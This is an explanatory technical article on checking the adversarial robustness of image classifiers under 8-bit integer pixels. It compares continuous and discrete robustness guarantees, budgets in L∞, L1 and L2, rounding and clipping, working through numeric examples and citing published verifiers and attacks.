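# Checking the adversarial robustness of image classifiers when pixels are 8-bit integers

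## Pixels, classifiers and robustness checks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters fitted to labelled examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to a picture, often too small for a person to detect, can make a classifier assign it to the wrong class. A robustness check tries to establish whether any such change exists for a given picture and classifier. Ordinary image files store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most checking programs search over real numbers, which can give a different answer from a search over whole numbers.

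An attack program can slightly alter a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and report that the classifier now gives a wrong label. But when the user saves the altered picture as a PNG file, opens the file and runs the classifier on it, the label is right again. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found many questions about this problem on the code-sharing site GitHub, including on the pages of the testing and attack tools DeepXplore, Foolbox and CleverHans. They trace the problem to the conversion of pixel values from real numbers back to integers.

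PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, does the conversion in one line of code. Its save_image function, shown in *Source code for torchvision.utils*, multiplies each value by 255, adds 0.5, limits the result to the range 0 to 255 and converts it to an 8-bit integer, which drops the fraction. If the attack had raised a pixel value from 120 to 120.3, the function would compute 120.8 and write 120, the original value. If the attack moved every pixel by less than half a unit, the saved picture is identical to the original photograph.

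### From the file to the network

In an 8-bit image, each channel of a pixel takes one of 256 values, the integers 0 to 255. Each value is called a *grey level*, even in colour images, where a pixel has one each for red, green and blue. A *stored image* is an image whose channel values are all such integers. According to *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), JPEG and BMP normally use 8 bits per channel, and PNG allows 8 or 16. TIFF and OpenEXR can hold fractional values but have limited use in AI.

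Before a network reads the grey levels, some fixed arithmetic, the *normalisation*, turns them into numbers of a convenient size. ResNet-50, a standard classifier for photographs, is a typical case. After resizing and cropping the picture, the pipeline in PyTorch's *resnet50* rescales each channel value to the range from 0 to 1, as PyTorch's *ToTensor* does when it loads an 8-bit picture. It then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, the formula in PyTorch's *Normalize*, with separate constants for each channel.

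For a red value of 120, the first step gives 120/255 = 0.4706. Subtracting the red mean, 0.485, leaves −0.0144, and dividing by the red standard deviation, 0.229, gives −0.063. A red value of 121 comes out at −0.046. No 8-bit image can give the network a red value between those two. The same arithmetic for all three channels gives:

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Grey level 0 | Grey level 120 | Grey level 255 | One step |
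|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.118 | −0.063 | 2.249 | 0.01712 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.036 | 0.065 | 2.429 | 0.01751 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.804 | 0.287 | 2.640 | 0.01743 |

The network therefore reads at most 256 distinct numbers per channel, and the spacing between them differs from channel to channel. Here the difference is small, about 2 per cent between red and green, but it means that one tolerance applied after normalisation does not allow the same number of grey levels in each colour. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, stress that the processed values stay discrete even though the program holds them as floating-point numbers, a format that could represent a great many values in between. (They count 255 possible values; 0 to 255 inclusive makes 256.)

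There is no standard normalisation. Bu and colleagues give three examples for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a grey level i, the attack tool ZOO gives its network i/255 − 0.5. Keras, a library for building neural networks, uses 2i/255 − 1 for one network and only subtracts a mean from i for two others. Raising i by one therefore raises the input by 1/255, 2/255 or 1. A change of 0.01 in the input corresponds to 2.55 grey levels under the first rule, 1.275 under the second and 0.01 under the third, so a tolerance is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

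The deployed classifier normalises a stored image and then applies the network to the result. Bu and colleagues write this as f = g ∘ T, where T is the normalisation and g is the network. To write an attack's output to a file, a tool also needs a reverse map, T⁻¹. This map recovers a stored image d exactly from its normalised form, so T⁻¹(T(d)) = d. But because T⁻¹ must output integers, T(T⁻¹(v)) usually differs slightly from an arbitrary real-valued array v, and g may label the two differently. In the opening case, the attack program had tested g on v, and the user tested f on the file.

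Including the normalisation in the function under attack does not by itself cure this. Foolbox lets a user hand over the means and standard deviations together with the network and set bounds of 0 and 1. Distances then have the same meaning in every channel, but the bounds alone do not confine the search to multiples of 1/255. (8-bit input is also a separate matter from quantised networks, whose weights and internal values are themselves low-precision integers.)

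### Adversarial examples, budgets and norms

An *adversarial example* is an input that is close to a correctly classified picture but is itself misclassified. The attacker chooses the wrong class in advance in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong class in an untargeted one. Robustness checks normally consider untargeted attacks because they are meant to show that the label does not change at all.

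The *budget*, written ε, is the largest change that a check allows, and a *norm* is the rule for measuring the change. Four norms are common. Suppose a two-pixel greyscale image has grey levels (100, 200), and we make two altered versions of it. In (103, 196), the pixels change by +3 and −4. In (100, 207), only the second pixel changes, by +7.

| Norm | What it measures | Change to (103, 196) | Change to (100, 207) |
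|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many pixels differ | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 7 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 4 | 7 |

A budget of 5 in L2 or L∞ allows the first altered image but not the second. An L0 budget of 1 allows only the second, and any L1 budget allows both or neither.

An L∞ budget limits how much each pixel may change but lets every pixel change. An L0 budget limits how many pixels may change, but not how much each one changes. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a proof of robustness with an L0 budget of ε as a guarantee that the label stays the same for any change to up to ε pixels. In colour images, the L0 count also depends on how channels are treated. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels differs, whereas an earlier attack, JSMA, counted each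 channel separately.

Many papers scale pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 before measuring changes, so going from black to white is a change of 1 instead of 255. An L∞ budget of 0.1 on that scale is 25.5 grey levels. The same factor of 255 converts L1 and L2, but L0 needs no conversion because it is a count. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Bu and colleagues add that a norm used to approximate human perception should compare integer images with each other.

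### Margins, attacks and verifiers

A network gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest one. The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin always means misclassification. If a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.9 for "fox", the margin is 0.3. A change that lowers the "cat" score by 0.2 and raises the "dog" score by 0.2 brings the margin to −0.1, and the classifier picks "dog". Networks usually convert scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a margin of m, the correct class then has eᵐ times the probability of the highest-scoring other class, so at −0.1 "cat" has about 90 per cent of the probability of "dog".

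An *attack* is a program that searches for an input with a negative margin. When the network's parameters are known, most attacks use its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that, according to the gradient, lowers the margin. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and bring the result back within the budget whenever it exceeds it.

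A successful attack shows that a classifier is not robust, at least for the kind of input on which it succeeded, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the classifier is robust. For example, a defence called defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, which found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the defended networks.

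A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change causes a misclassification, or else to find a change that does. In a common setup described in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), an extra layer at the end of the network subtracts each other class's score from the correct class's score. The verifier has to show that all these differences, and therefore the margin, stay positive over the whole neighbourhood of the image. Many verifiers do this by computing a lower bound on the margin. A bound of 0.05 completes the proof, but a bound of −0.2 is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

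A *sound* verifier never certifies a false property, so if it reports that a classifier is robust around an image, the classifier is robust there. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The lower-bound method is sound but, used alone, incomplete, because it can end without finding either.

Both words are defined relative to a set of inputs. Bu and colleagues point out that several verifiers described as complete, including MIPVerify and ReluVal, are complete only for the network on real-valued inputs. They are not complete for the deployed classifier, which takes integers, because they can stop at a counterexample whose pixel values are not integers.

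### Three nested sets of inputs

Let x be the original stored image, written as a list of n channel values in grey levels. A check with budget ε could cover any of three sets:

- all real vectors within distance ε of x;
- the real vectors within ε whose values all lie in the *valid range*, from 0 to 255;
- the stored images within ε, whose values are all integers from 0 to 255.

Each set contains the next. Take a two-pixel image (1, 200) and an L∞ budget of 2.5 grey levels. In the first set, the first pixel can take any value from −1.5 to 3.5 and the second any value from 197.5 to 202.5. The second set excludes values outside the valid range, so the first pixel can only go from 0 to 3.5. The third set contains only stored images, whose pixels are integers, so the first pixel can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the second can be 198, 199, 200, 201 or 202, giving 20 images. On the 0-to-1 scale, *Walking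 on the Edge* (2019) describes the stored images as a grid inside the box of all real-valued images. The grid spacing is 1/(L − 1), where L is the number of levels, or 1/255 for 256 levels.

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Even an L∞ budget of one grey level then allows up to 3 to the power 150,528 stored images, a number with more than 71,000 digits. The set is finite, but too large for any program to check every image.

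The gap between the first set and the second can be wide. *SparseFool* (2018) reports on an attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts, without keeping their values between black (0) and white (255). Once the values were clipped to that range, the attack fooled the classifier only 13 per cent of the time.

The opening case concerns the difference between the second set and the third. The attack program had found a *real-valued counterexample*, a misclassified real-valued input within the budget, but the user wanted an *8-bit counterexample*, a misclassified stored image within the budget. Carlini and Wagner address the same difference by searching the valid range as if pixels were real numbers, rounding the result to integers, and counting a success only if the rounded image still fools the network.

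Researchers disagree about what a robustness check should cover. Some hold that it should cover every real-valued input, including those an image file cannot store. Others count only storable images. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, call the usual real-valued definition of an attack "incorrect" because the attacker needs an image made of pixels. *No Soundness in the Real World* represents a third view, which concerns the calculation as well as the inputs. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at almost every operation, so on this view a proof about exact real arithmetic is not yet a proof about the classifier in use.

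## What a continuous and a discrete guarantee each say

A proof over all real-valued inputs and a proof over stored images concern the same classifier and the same budget, and differ only in the inputs they cover. Let x be a stored image with n channel values, and let m(r) be the classifier's margin on an input r measured in grey levels. Normalisation is simple arithmetic that works equally well on fractions, so m(r) exists even when r is not a stored image. A budget of ε on the 0-to-1 scale is 255ε grey levels, and the two guarantees are:

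- *Continuous guarantee*: m(r) > 0 for every r in [0, 255]ⁿ with ‖r − x‖ ≤ 255ε.
- *Discrete guarantee*: m(z) > 0 for every z in {0, 1, …, 255}ⁿ with ‖z − x‖ ≤ 255ε.

The double bars stand for the chosen norm (L1, L2 or L∞). A margin of exactly zero is a tie between two classes and counts as a failure in both formulas.

The continuous guarantee implies the discrete one. Any stored image z within the budget has integer channel values from 0 to 255. These values also lie in the interval [0, 255], so z is one of the inputs r in the first formula, and the continuous guarantee gives m(z) > 0. This holds for any network. A single 8-bit counterexample therefore disproves both guarantees.

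The two formulas must share a budget, and rounding the decimal down can break this. The fraction 8/255 is 0.0313725…. If a user types 0.03137 into a verifier, the budget becomes 7.99935 grey levels, and the search leaves out every image in which some channel changes by 8. A proof then gives a discrete guarantee for only 7 grey levels. Typing 0.0314, which is 8.007 grey levels, keeps those images in the search.

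### A network with only one of the two guarantees

The converse fails, as a one-pixel example shows. Suppose a two-class network classifies a greyscale image whose only pixel has grey level t. It uses the ReLU function, max(0, s), which most image networks apply after each layer. The correct class scores ReLU(t − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − t), and the other class always scores 0.2. At most one of the ReLU terms is positive, so their sum is |t − 0.5| and the margin is |t − 0.5| − 0.2.

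| Grey level t | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Suppose the original pixel is black (t = 0) and the budget is one grey level. The only stored images within the budget are 0 and 1, both with a margin of 0.3, so the discrete guarantee holds. The continuous guarantee fails because the network misclassifies every value between 0.3 and 0.7. A complete verifier for real-valued inputs would correctly return a counterexample such as t = 0.5, but saving that input to an 8-bit file would turn it into 0 or 1, both of which the classifier labels correctly. In this example the margin is positive at all 256 grey levels, so no 8-bit image file fools the classifier, whatever the budget.

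The example depends on a score that changes by a full unit per grey level, which is steep for one pixel. In large images the slopes can be smaller because small changes in many channels add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if the n weights of a linear score have average size w and every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score moves by εwn. For 150,528 channels and an average weight of only 0.0001 per grey level, half a grey level in each channel moves the score by about 7.5. They remark that a classifier has no rational basis for reacting to changes below the precision of its input, such as 1/255 for 8-bit images, but their formula shows how a linear model can still react strongly to them.

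*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows the same gap in a guarantee designed for images. Its classifier averages the network's output over many coarse versions of the picture. To make a coarse version, it draws split points in the range of each channel and replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the interval it falls in. Two pictures can only receive different coarse versions if a split point falls between their values. For stored images, the method draws the split points from the half-levels (0.5, 1.5 and so on), and the number of half-levels between two stored values equals their difference. The chance of a split is therefore proportional to the difference, which limits how fast the averaged score can change. This limit does not carry over to real-valued inputs. The values 120.4 and 120.6 are only 0.2 apart, but the half-level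 120.5 lies between them, so the chance of a split is as large as for a whole grey level. Levine and Feizi therefore state this version of their theorem for quantised inputs only.

### What a user can conclude from a check

A check can end in a proof, a counterexample or neither, and the proof or counterexample can concern either set of inputs.

| Result of the check | Continuous guarantee | Discrete guarantee | What a user can claim |
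|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over all real-valued inputs | Holds | Holds | No image file within the budget fools the classifier, and no fractional array does |
| Proof over stored images only | Open | Holds | No image file within the budget fools the classifier |
| Real-valued counterexample that is not a stored image | Fails | Open | A fractional array fools the network, but perhaps no file does |
| The same, together with a proof over stored images | Fails | Holds | Image files within the budget are safe, but fractional arrays are not |
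| 8-bit counterexample | Fails | Fails | This particular file fools the classifier |
| No proof and no counterexample | Open | Open | This search did not settle the question |

The difference also affects the percentages that people report for whole test sets. Suppose a verifier for real-valued inputs runs on 100 images. It proves 60 robust, finds fractional counterexamples for 30 and runs out of time on the other 10. A continuous guarantee then holds for between 60 and 70 of the images, but a discrete guarantee could hold for anywhere from 60 to 100. If 20 of the 30 counterexamples still fool the classifier after rounding and remain within the budget, the upper limit for the discrete guarantee falls to 80. It is therefore safe to report that 60 per cent of the image files were proved robust, but not that 30 per cent are vulnerable.

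### Budgets in whole grey levels

Two stored images differ by a whole number of grey levels in every channel. Under an L∞ budget of ε, a channel can therefore change by at most floor(255ε) grey levels, which is the *effective budget* for stored images.

| ε on the 0-to-1 scale | 255ε | Effective budget in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.765 | 0 |
| 1/255 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 2 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
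| 0.1 | 25.5 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 76 |

When the budget is below 1/255, the only stored image within it is the original. The discrete guarantee then holds whenever the classifier labels the original correctly, but the continuous guarantee still needs a proof and may be false. In the one-pixel example, the continuous guarantee already fails at a budget of 0.3 grey levels.

The discrete guarantee also stays the same as ε increases from one whole grey level until it reaches the next. Someone who wants a discrete guarantee for ε = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, can therefore give a real-valued verifier a budget of 25/255, which shrinks the search space without excluding any stored image. The reduction is small here, but rounding 1.9 grey levels down to 1 nearly halves the range of every channel. Bu and colleagues likewise replaced 0.3 with 76/255 when they tuned an attack to avoid rounding errors.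 Many benchmarks use whole grey levels from the start. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), for example, lists budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

The formula assumes that ε is on the 0-to-1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate their attack on GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet network, with ε = 0.007. They explain that this corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one grey level, after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be about 1.8 grey levels.

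With an effective budget of k, each channel can take up to 2k + 1 values: the original, k darker ones and k brighter ones. (Channels close to black or white have fewer.) A box around an image with n channel values contains up to (2k + 1)ⁿ stored images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 channel values, so its box contains up to 3^3072 stored images at 1/255, a number with 1,466 digits, and up to 17^3072 at 8/255, a number with 3,780 digits.

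For some budgets, a program can run the classifier on every allowed image. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. With an L0 budget of one pixel, any one of the 784 pixels can change to any of 255 other values, which makes 199,921 stored images including the original.

### Worst cases at the corners of the box

The two guarantees coincide for some classifiers. One example is a linear classifier with two classes, whose margin is w·r + b for some weights w and a constant b, under an L∞ budget of k whole grey levels. An attacker lowers the margin the most by reducing every channel with a positive weight by k and raising every channel with a negative weight by k, which lowers the margin by k times the sum of the absolute weights. This worst case is a corner of the box of allowed inputs, and its channel values are integers because the original values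 and k are integers. They are still integers if the box is cut off at black and white, which are 0 and 255. The worst case is therefore an image that can be stored in 8 bits, so both guarantees hold if its margin is positive and both fail otherwise.

With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest of several linear functions, one for each wrong class. Each function has its minimum at a corner, so the margin does too.

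The budget must be a whole number of grey levels. Suppose a two-pixel image is (100, 200), the weights are 0.3 and −0.2, and the bias b is 11.1. The margin is 30 − 40 + 11.1 = 1.1, and each grey level of budget lowers the worst-case margin by 0.5.

| L∞ budget in grey levels | Worst real-valued input | Its margin | Worst stored image | Its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (98, 202) | 0.1 | (98, 202) | 0.1 |
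| 2.5 | (97.5, 202.5) | −0.15 | (98, 202) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (97, 203) | −0.4 | (97, 203) | −0.4 |

At 2.5 grey levels, even this linear classifier has the discrete guarantee without the continuous one. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε, so, as Bonnet and colleagues point out, its output is a stored image only when ε is a whole number of grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the method finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier. When they applied it with ε = 0.25 to a logistic regression model that distinguished threes from sevens, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. But 0.25 is 63.75 grey levels, so the exact worst case is not a stored image.

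Each ReLU switches between zero and a straight line, so a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear only within each one. The worst case in the box lies at a corner of one of these regions. The borders between regions depend on the weights and can fall anywhere between the grey levels, so the worst case can too. In the one-pixel example, the border is at t = 0.5.

The worst case can also be a stored image inside the box. Suppose the one-pixel network instead has a margin of |t − 11| − 0.2, and the original is t = 10 with a budget of two grey levels. The margins at the corners, 8 and 12, are 2.8 and 0.8, but the margin at t = 11 is −0.2, so the classifier gets that image wrong. Testing only the corners would miss this 8-bit counterexample, so it proves neither the continuous nor the discrete guarantee.

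In practice, attacks on deep networks tend to end at corners. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, explain that each step of projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack, approximates the network as linear and therefore moves toward a corner. They ran the attack on CIFAR-10 images until it converged, with a budget of 8 grey levels and a network trained to resist attacks, and most of the changes ended at −8 or +8. They then built a search that considers only corners. On 100 random images, its best version reached slightly higher values of the attack's objective than projected gradient descent did.

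This suggests that for L∞ budgets of whole grey levels, a search limited to stored images often loses little. The observation holds for most of the changes but not all, depends on the size of the box, and does not locate the true worst case, which neither search is certain to find. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes two attacks, RayS and ADBA, that use the same observation and search only over directions in which every channel moves up or down by the same amount. RayS finds that amount by binary search. This search can easily stop at a fraction of a grey level, and the result is then a corner of a box but not a stored image.

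### Budgets in L2

An L2 budget limits the total change, so an even change across a large image can be small at each channel value. A budget of ε = 0.5 is 127.5 grey levels. Spread evenly over the 150,528 channel values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it allows a change of 127.5/√150,528, or about 0.33 of a grey level, per value. Rounding every value to the nearest integer then gives back the original image.

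Stored images can still differ within the budget, but only in some of their channels. Changing j channels by one grey level each gives an L2 distance of √j, so a budget of 127.5 grey levels allows at most 16,256 channels to change (127.5², rounded down), or about 11 per cent of them. Rounding the budget itself down to 127 would be a mistake, because L2 distances between stored images are square roots of whole numbers and need not be whole.

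A linear classifier with equal weights in all channels shows how much this matters. Over real-valued inputs, the margin drops most when every channel changes by the same amount. That drop is the weight times 127.5 × √150,528, or about 49,467 times the weight. For stored images, the drop is the weight times the sum of the absolute changes. Each change is a whole number, so it is never larger than its square. The sum is therefore at most the sum of squares, which the budget limits to 16,256. Real-valued inputs can lower the margin about three times as far. The table repeats the calculation for other common budgets, ignoring the limits at black and white.

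| ε | Grey levels | Even change per channel | Channels that can change by one level | Largest drop in margin, real-valued divided by stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 36 | 0.09 | 1,296 (0.9%) | 10.8 |
| 127/255 | 127 | 0.33 | 16,129 (10.7%) | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 0.33 | 16,256 (10.8%) | 3.0 |
| 1 | 255 | 0.66 | 65,025 (43.2%) | 1.5 |

Researchers use these budgets. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a provable accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm below 127/255, and *LipNeXt* (2026) reports results at both 36/255 and 1. Equal weights are an extreme case, and the ratio shrinks when a few channels have much larger weights than the rest, because the changes to a stored image can then be concentrated in those channels. But for L2 budgets, even a linear classifier can have a large gap between the two guarantees.

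Rounding can also push an input out of the L2 budget. At ε = 1, which is 255 grey levels, a change spread evenly over all 150,528 channel values is about 0.66 of a grey level in each. If every change rounds to 1, the L2 distance grows to √150,528, or about 388 grey levels. The rounded image may well fool the classifier, but it is not an 8-bit counterexample for that budget.

### How far rounding can move the margin

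The two guarantees can be related more closely if the margin m changes by at most L per grey level of L∞ distance, so that |m(r) − m(s)| ≤ L‖r − s‖∞ for any two inputs r and s. Rounding r to the nearest stored image moves each channel by at most half a grey level, so it changes the margin by at most L/2.

When the L∞ budget is a whole number of grey levels, each channel's limits are integers, so rounding keeps an input inside the box. If a real-valued counterexample has a margin below −L/2, the rounded image still has a negative margin and is therefore an 8-bit counterexample. If every stored image in the box has a margin above L/2, the discrete check also establishes the continuous guarantee, because every real-valued input in the box is at most half a grey level from one of those images and so has a positive margin.

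With L = 0.2, for example, rounding changes the margin by at most 0.1, so a counterexample with a margin of −0.15 is still a counterexample after rounding, but one with a margin of −0.05 may not be. If the smallest margin among the stored images is 0.12, no real-valued input in the box has a margin below 0.02.

In the one-pixel example, L is 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The stored images have margins of 0.3, which is too small to certify the space between them. The counterexample's margin of −0.2 is too close to zero to guarantee that it would stay misclassified after rounding. The threshold cannot be lowered in general, because if the other class scored 0 instead of 0.2, both stored images would have a margin of exactly 0.5 and the margin halfway between them would be exactly 0.

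Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, prove a more general version for grids with any spacing and for other norms, and use it to estimate the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. If the margins at the grid points are large enough, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a grid cell farther away than the nearest one anywhere. Under this condition, with a spacing of one grey level and the L∞ norm, if the nearest 8-bit counterexample is 5 grey levels away, the nearest real-valued one is between 4.5 and 5 grey levels away. The condition also applies to grid points that the classifier gets wrong, where the wrong class must win by a large enough margin. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*,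 make a similar argument for L0 budgets, where a few chosen pixels range over a grid from black to white and the others stay fixed.

The bound requires a value for L. The margin is the difference between two class scores, so if each score changes by at most c per grey level, the margin changes by at most 2c. Published constants usually refer to inputs on the 0-to-1 scale and must be divided by 255. For constants that refer to inputs after ResNet-50's normalisation, the conversion factor is at most 0.0175, the largest change that one grey level makes in any of the three colour channels. Wu and colleagues note that a tight constant is difficult to estimate, and a loose one makes the threshold L/2 too high to be useful. A large margin does not remove the need for a tight constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, explains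 that a standard network may have a larger margin at an image than one of these networks and still lose it within a much shorter distance.

When L is known, a simpler test uses only the original image x. If the margin at x is m(x), no input closer than m(x)/L can have a negative margin. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a theorem of this type for general p-norms. For an L∞ budget of k grey levels, the test requires m(x) > kL. Checking every stored image within the budget requires a margin of only L/2 at each, but there are up to (2k + 1)ⁿ of them.

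In L2 the bound is much weaker. Rounding can move every channel by half a grey level, which is an L2 distance of √n/2, or 194 grey levels for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Let L₂ be the most that the margin can change per grey level of L2 distance. The bound guarantees that a counterexample survives rounding only if its margin is below −194 L₂. But at ε = 0.5 the budget is 127.5 grey levels, so the margin of a correctly classified image cannot fall below −127.5 L₂, and the bound can never show that a counterexample survives. Certifying the space between stored images would require margins above 194 L₂ at those images, but an original image with a margin above 127.5 L₂ already passes the simpler test, which needs no grid.

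Wu and colleagues' proof relies on a lemma that every input in the perturbation ball lies within half a cell diagonal of some grid point that is also in the ball. This is true for L∞ boxes of whole grey levels but not for L2 balls in general. For example, with two pixels and an L2 budget of one grey level, a change of (0.7, 0.7) has an L2 size of 0.99, so the changed input is inside the ball. The nearest grid point, (1, 1), is outside the ball, 1.41 from its centre. The nearest grid points inside the ball, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 0.76 from the input, which is more than half the diagonal, 0.71. Checking only the stored images within an L2 budget therefore leaves some real-valued inputs near the edge uncovered. Covering them would require checking stored images somewhat beyond the budget as well.

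## What the limit at black and white changes

Both guarantees confine every channel value to the range from 0 to 255, because no pixel is darker than black or brighter than white. Most robustness checks respect this limit even when they ignore integers. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, give a practical reason: a program can trivially detect an input outside the range. (A program that can feed a network 120.3 can also feed it −3, so anyone who admits fractions needs a separate argument for the limit.)

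A proof that ignores the limit still holds for images, because it covers every allowed pixel value and some that aren't allowed. But a counterexample found without the limit may not be a valid image, since it may need a pixel darker than black.

### Clipping the budget

*Clipping* replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 255 with 255. Under an L∞ budget of k whole grey levels, a channel with value v can therefore range from max(0, v − k) to min(255, v + k). For a budget of 8 grey levels:

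| Original value | Lowest | Highest | Stored values allowed | Width of the real-valued interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 136 | 17 | 16 |
| 250 | 242 | 255 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

MNIST digits have a mostly black background, so clipping affects most of their pixels. If 600 of a digit's 784 pixels are black and the budget is 0.1, or 25 whole grey levels, clipping leaves each black pixel 26 possible values instead of 51. Across all 600, this divides the number of possible stored images by (51/26)⁶⁰⁰, a number with 176 digits.

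Clipping also limits how much damage an attack can do. Suppose a linear classifier gives all 784 pixels weights of the same size, and 600 of the pixels are black, half of them with positive weights. To lower the margin, an attacker would have to darken those 300 pixels, which is impossible. The attacker can still change the other 484 pixels by the full budget, provided the 184 that form the digit are far enough from black and white. The largest drop in the margin is then 484/784, or 62 per cent, of what it would be without the limit.

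For L∞ budgets, the clipped set is still a box, so a verifier only needs different lower and upper bounds for each channel, which it can read from the query. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) defines robustness this way, and its verifier, MIPVerify, checks the inputs that are both within the budget and in the valid range. MIPVerify translates the network into linear constraints, plus a binary variable for each ReLU whose input might be either negative or positive. These variables make the problem hard to solve, and tighter input bounds can remove some of them.

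Suppose a ReLU receives p + q + 3, where p and q are two black pixels with a budget of 8. Without clipping, each pixel ranges from −8 to 8 and the sum from −13 to 19, so the ReLU may be active or inactive. With clipping, each pixel ranges from 0 to 8 and the sum from 3 to 19, so the ReLU is always active and needs no binary variable.

On an MNIST network with a budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues tried computing the bounds inside the network from the full range of black to white and imposing the budget only afterwards. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour spent once on reusable bounds. They did not measure the effect of clipping, but their result shows that the starting intervals can greatly affect the time per image, and clipping tightens those intervals with almost no extra computation.

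The limits must be on the same scale as the input. After ResNet-50's normalisation, the red channel runs from −2.118 to 2.249. A tool that clipped normalised red values to the range 0 to 1 would allow only 8-bit red values between about 124 and 182.

### L1 and L2 budgets

In L1 and L2, the set of inputs within the budget is not a box, and cutting it off at black and white changes its shape. Croce and Hein (2021) studied how this affects attacks in *Mind the Box*, and explain that the effect is largest in L1 because the usual budgets there are much larger. For CIFAR-10, they compare budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. If an attacker could use the whole budget on one channel of one pixel, the L1 budget would allow a change of 3,060 grey levels, which is twelve times the distance from black to white. The L2 and L∞ budgets would allow changes of 127.5 and 8 grey levels.

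Earlier L1 versions of projected gradient descent moved the result of each step to the nearest point within the L1 budget, then clipped it to the range between black and white. Clipping shortened some of the changes, and the attack did not use the freed budget on other pixels.

Clipping pixel values to the 0–255 range after enforcing an L1 budget can leave part of the budget unused. For example, suppose an attack on the two-pixel image (235, 100) has a budget of 60 grey levels, and one step proposes (305, 150), a change of +70 and +50. The nearest point within the budget is (275, 120), which reduces both changes by 30. Clipping then gives (255, 120), a total change of only 40. The nearest point that satisfies both the budget and the pixel range is (255, 140), which uses all 60.

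Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never lands farther from the original than the exact method, and that under fairly weak conditions it lands strictly closer, in which case the attack cannot reach part of the allowed set. They also show that the exact method takes time proportional to d log d for d channel values, the same order as for the L1 budget alone.

The limit also changes the best direction for a step. Without the limit, an attacker lowers a linear margin most by putting the whole L1 budget into the channel with the largest weight. With it, the attacker pushes that channel to black or white, then does the same to the channel with the next largest weight, and so on until the budget is used up. A channel with a random value has on average half its range left in the harmful direction, so a budget of 12 changes roughly 24 channels. Croce and Hein use this result to explain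 why earlier attacks worked better when they changed many channels per step.

For a stored image, the room left in each channel is a whole number of grey levels. If the L1 budget is also a whole number of grey levels, this procedure ends at a stored image. For linear classifiers, the continuous and discrete guarantees are therefore the same under such L1 budgets, as they are under L∞ budgets of whole grey levels.

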